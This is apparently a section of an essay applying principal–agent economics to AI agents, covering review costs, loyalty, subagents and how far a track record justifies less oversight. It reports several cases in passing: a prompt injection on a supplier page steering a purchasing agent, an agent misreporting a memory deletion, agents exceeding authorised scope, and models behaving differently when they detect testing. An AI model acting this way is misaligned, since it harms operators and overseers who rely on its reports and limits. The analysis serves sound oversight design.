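AI agents also have no minimum standard of professional conduct, according to Cheong and colleagues. Someone who hires an accountant gets a standard that licensing exams, professional codes, malpractice cases and insurers have built up over decades. Benchmarks rank models, but a court or a customer can't use a score to determine what careful conduct would have been. The operator therefore has to write explicit rules for much of what a profession would normally supply.

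People also expect an agent to report honestly on its own work, which requires it to know what it has done. In another case, an agent said it had deleted certain names from its memory, but it had removed them only from a stored file. The names were still in the current session's text, and the agent didn't distinguish between the two. Agents are also poor at estimating their own costs. Cheong and colleagues cite a finding that the amount of text a model processes, which determines the bill, can vary up to 30-fold between runs of the same coding task. An agent's estimate, unlike a builder's, is a poor basis for approving a job unless the harness also enforces a spending limit.

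### Speed

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that may place orders of up to 50,000 rupees without asking. The agent reads a supplier's web page that contains a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It then places 40 orders with the only remaining supplier, at 20% above the market price, before the monthly review.

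Every order stayed within the limit. If each was for the full 50,000 rupees, the company overpaid by about 8,300 rupees per order and 333,000 in total. The book argues that a clerk who misreads one page makes one bad order, while the agent repeats the mistake until someone corrects the page or stops the agent. A clerk could also repeat a mistake, but would take longer, and a colleague might ask why everything suddenly came from the same supplier.

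Darapaneni and colleagues turn this into a small model. Let *a* be the share of actions that run without review, *c* the cost of reviewing one, and *h* the basic expected harm from an unreviewed one. Because unreviewed errors spread through other unreviewed actions, harm also rises with *a*, at a rate β. The expected cost per action is

*c* × (1 − *a*) + *h* × *a* × (1 + β*a*).

If errors don't spread (β = 0), the operator should review every action when the expected harm *h* exceeds the review cost *c*, and none when it doesn't. If errors do spread, the total cost can be lowest when the operator reviews only some actions and lets a share *a* = (*c* − *h*)/(2β*h*) run without review. With β = 1.5, that share is 78% when the expected harm is 30% of the review cost, 8% when it is 80%, and zero when the two are equal.

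Under the one-action rule, the operator doesn't review any action whose expected harm is below the cost of asking. This model gives a reason to review some of those actions anyway, since finding one error can prevent its repetition. But according to the book, nobody has measured β for a real agent. The model also assumes that review catches every error and that all actions are alike. An operator who can tell edits from emails should sort actions by type before choosing an overall share to review.

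An agent's speed also limits what a person can monitor. Kolt cites the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, who see something circular in relying on people to monitor systems designed to outperform them. But checking work can be much easier than doing it. The shop's owner can notice that 4,000 is the wrong number of personalised emails to send, even though she could not write that many in a minute.

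### Who the agent works for

Agency law describes a relationship between one principal and one agent, and it treats even a large firm's chain of delegation as a series of such pairs. Cheong and colleagues argue that an AI agent doesn't fit this model because the company that trained it, the company that hosts it, the developer of the harness, the makers of its tools and the user all partly control what it does. The user can't see most of this control, let alone change it.

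Outsiders can also influence a learned system more directly than they can influence a person. Someone can bribe an estate agent but can't control what the estate agent thinks. A language model processes its owner's instructions and a stranger's product review together as text, and may follow either. The model often can't verify who is speaking. In one of the cases from Shapira's group, someone obtained administrator access just by faking a display name.

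A person who catches someone in a deception will remember it, but an AI agent may recognise an attacker in one session and trust the same attacker in the next, because its context was cleared in between. The harness should therefore store important refusals and warnings outside the session.

Complete loyalty to the user would not be desirable either. Cheong and colleagues point out that an agent that ignored its provider's safety rules to serve one user could be dangerous. Human agents don't legally owe such loyalty, since they have no duty to follow an unlawful instruction. The shop's owner can reasonably ask to know whose other instructions the agent follows. Cheong and colleagues recommend that providers state plainly that their products owe users no legal duty of loyalty, and keep records of when a provider's rules override a user's goal.

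Agents can also hand work to other agents. According to Kolt, common law normally allows a human agent to appoint a subagent only with good reason to believe that the principal consents, or in an emergency when the principal can't be reached. An operator could adopt much the same rule for software, requiring approval for new subagents unless a standing rule allows them.

Each handover can also distort the original instruction. Darapaneni and colleagues calculate that if each handover has a 97% chance of preserving the principal's intent, that intent is lost 14% of the time after five handovers and 26% after ten. The 97% figure is only illustrative, and the calculation assumes that nobody corrects the errors along the way. Still, it suggests that an approval request near the end of a chain should show the principal's original words rather than the last agent's paraphrase.

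### Why the theory still applies in part

Darapaneni and colleagues argue for keeping the economic theory. They start from a 1976 paper by Michael Jensen and William Meckling, who divided the cost of delegation into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on binding itself to good conduct, and the loss that remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made.

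Jensen and Meckling wrote about managers and shareholders, whose interests conflict. If an AI agent has no interests, that cause of loss disappears, but three others remain. The person delegating can't write down everything she wants, so an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them unresolved. The agent also acts on information she never sees, such as a supplier's web page. And she sees the results but not the actions and reasoning that produced them. Incentive pay no longer helps, but monitoring and built-in limits do, such as approval requests, audits and permission boundaries.

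This argument is convincing for results that depend only on what the agent does, such as the cap on discounts, but less so for results that depend on motives, such as using fines to make an informant's report credible.

The owner can also check whether the theory describes her agent. Under the 21% cap, a faithful agent would set exactly 21% about 30% of the time, whenever the right discount is at least that high. An agent that leans 9 points upwards would do so about 60% of the time. If her agent sets 21% about that often, the theory fits fairly well and a cap is a sensible tool. If the discounts are scattered with no pattern, the agent's problem is more likely competence, and she would do better to check its figures than to adjust the cap. She would need a few dozen decisions to tell the two cases apart.

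### What the models imply about AI risk

The economist Robin Hanson and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano have disagreed about whether these models are relevant to much larger dangers. Christiano described a future in which AI systems pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, some of them also seek influence, and humanity gradually loses control over what happens. Hanson saw this as a claim about *agency rents*, the gains an agent can keep because the principal can't monitor it perfectly. He objected that the scenario required enormous rents, whereas economists' models usually produce modest ones.

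Christiano replied that rents of ordinary size would be enough. AI systems could collect modest gains over many jobs and later use the accumulated influence for purposes unrelated to those jobs. Principal–agent models estimate how much an agent can gain from a task but not what it does with the gains afterwards, so they neither support nor refute his scenario.

The models could still help estimate how large the rents would be. Harder tasks and weaker monitoring tend to raise them, and competition lowers them. Copying an AI agent is far easier than training another skilled worker, so competition between agents could be fierce. But copies of one AI model may not compete the way separate people do, and economists have done little work on this.

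The models are even less informative about accidents in which an agent does something its principal never thought of, because most of them assume that the principal knows every action available to the agent. For example, the shop's owner can calculate the best cap on discounts only if the agent has no other way to lower prices. If it can also issue vouchers and she hasn't thought of that, she is solving the wrong problem. Economists could add such blind spots to the models, but the results would then follow almost directly from what they assumed the principal had overlooked. Hanson considers this a weak objection because simple models, such as supply and demand, can be useful even when their conclusions follow quickly from their assumptions.

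He is right that a simple model can show an operator what to check. But the absence of disasters in existing models isn't reassuring, because their assumptions exclude the ways a disaster would happen. Very few include a principal who understands less than her agent. Most also assume contracts are enforceable, and Holmström's model and its successors assume the agent can't take an action outside the permitted set.

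That last assumption can fail. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed several incidents in which its agents exceeded their authorised scope, some of them during testing or training. An agent that is trying hard to finish a task may treat a limit as one more obstacle, even if it has no ambitions of its own. The incidents show that an operator has to test a boundary before relying on it, but not how often agents exceed their scope, because the disclosures don't give the total number of runs.

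### Trust built on a track record

People often earn discretion through experience. A business owner might check every email a new employee writes, then stop after a few good months. A natural proposal is to treat AI agents the same way, requiring close approval at first and less as they prove reliable. How well this works depends mostly on how many actions are in the agent's record.

Suppose each action independently has a chance *p* of going wrong. The chance that *n* actions all go right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *e* to the power −*pn*. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the error rate at which all *n* actions would go right only 5% of the time. Since *e*⁻³ is about 0.05, *pn* is about 3 at that rate, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% after 300 actions without an error.

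This assumes that someone would have noticed every error. If the record consists only of approvals, it shows only that the reviewer refused nothing, and the bound becomes 3/(*n* × *d*), where *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. If reviewers catch only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's paid testers did, 300 approvals without a refusal provide as much evidence as about 41 fully checked actions, and *p* could be as high as 7%.

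The one-action rule gives the error rate at which the owner can stop asking. If the reviewer never refuses a wanted action, this rate is *c*/(*d* × *L*). The table uses *c* = $0.50 and *d* = 0.5, and assumes the shop runs one session a week with 45 edits, one deployment and two emails.

| Action | Loss if it goes wrong | Stop asking when *p* is below | Fully checked actions needed, with no errors | Time at the shop's pace |
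|---|---|---|---|---|
| File edit | $20 | 5% | 60 | Under two weeks |
| Deployment | $400 | 0.25% | 1,200 | 23 years |
| Customer email | $5,000 | 0.02% | 15,000 | 144 years |

A track record can therefore justify letting edits run almost immediately, but the shop will never build one long enough to justify the same for bulk emails. A single error would raise the number of emails needed from 15,000 to nearly 24,000.

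If the record consists of ordinary approvals instead of full checks, the owner needs 3 × *L*/*c* clean approvals, which is 30,000 for the emails. This number doesn't depend on how good the reviewer is, because two effects cancel. A reviewer who misses more errors makes the record weaker evidence, but also makes each approval request less valuable, so the owner can tolerate a higher error rate before asking is worthwhile.

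The 95% standard is cautious, and an owner who acts on her best estimate needs less evidence. If she starts out thinking every error rate is equally likely, her estimate of the error rate after *n* clean actions is about 1/*n*. She then needs 5,000 clean emails, which would still take 48 years at two a week.

The owner could ask an agent to write 15,000 practice emails, which she couldn't ask of an employee. But someone would have to check them, and at $0.50 each that would cost at least $7,500, or more if the checks are thorough. Dropping approval for two emails a week would save her $52 a year, so for an action this rare and this expensive, it is much cheaper to keep asking for approval.

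A provider with many customers can collect cases faster. If 10,000 shops each send two bulk emails a week, they produce 20,000 cases weekly. To use these cases, the provider would need the shops' permission, a reliable way to find the errors, and some reason to think that the shops resemble one another.

The owner can reduce the loss instead of waiting for a longer record. If the harm is proportional to the number of recipients, limiting each email to 100 customers cuts the amount at risk from $5,000 to $125. The tolerable error rate then rises to 0.8%, and 375 fully checked emails would be enough. She would also need to limit the weekly total.

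### When a record stops counting

All these figures are based on the assumption that the next action will resemble the previous ones. That is often fair for a person, because an employee who was careful in March is probably careful in April. But an AI agent can become a different system overnight when the provider updates the model.

If the provider releases a new version every three months, the shop sends only 26 bulk emails per version. Even if all 26 go out without an error, the true error rate could still be about 11%. The earlier record is still useful, since a new version is often similar to the old one, but the owner can't simply add the two records together. She also can't assume that a better model is more reliable. Cheong and colleagues cite an evaluation of 14 leading agents by Stephan Rabanser's group, which found that reliability had not improved as much as accuracy over 18 months.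 Agents that could solve a task often failed to do so consistently when they tried it again.

New kinds of task cause a similar problem. Three hundred good newsletters are weak evidence of how the agent will handle a product recall, where the wording has legal consequences and the right recipients depend on batch numbers. People also make mistakes in unfamiliar work, but they are more often aware than the agent that the work is unfamiliar. The harness can help by keeping a separate record for each class of action and requiring approval again when a new class appears.

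The calculation also treats errors as independent, but an agent that misunderstands a price format may get every price in that session wrong. Three hundred error-free actions over ten sessions may then amount to only ten independent tests, which would be consistent with a fault in up to 26% of sessions.

Copies of an agent share the same faults. If ten employees each have an independent 2% chance of misreading an instruction, it is almost impossible that all ten will misread it. Ten copies of one agent given the same instruction might all misread it 2% of the time. The average number of mistakes is the same, but the copies make theirs all at once, which is harder for the owner to deal with. A second copy is also a poor check on the first, because it tends to make the same mistakes.

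Finally, the agent may behave differently when no one is checking. Some models can recognise when they are being tested, and researchers already have to account for this when they design tests. An agent's record while a human approves every email may therefore not predict what it will do once it can send emails without approval. Employees also behave differently under observation, but an employer usually has other signs of their character.

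The owner can get better evidence from actions that would do only as much harm as she can tolerate. She could let the edits run without approval and audit a random sample, with no hint to the agent about which ones she will check. If the sampled edits are as good as those the agent made under approval, she has some reason to think that observation makes little difference to its edits. She still won't know whether the same is true of the emails.
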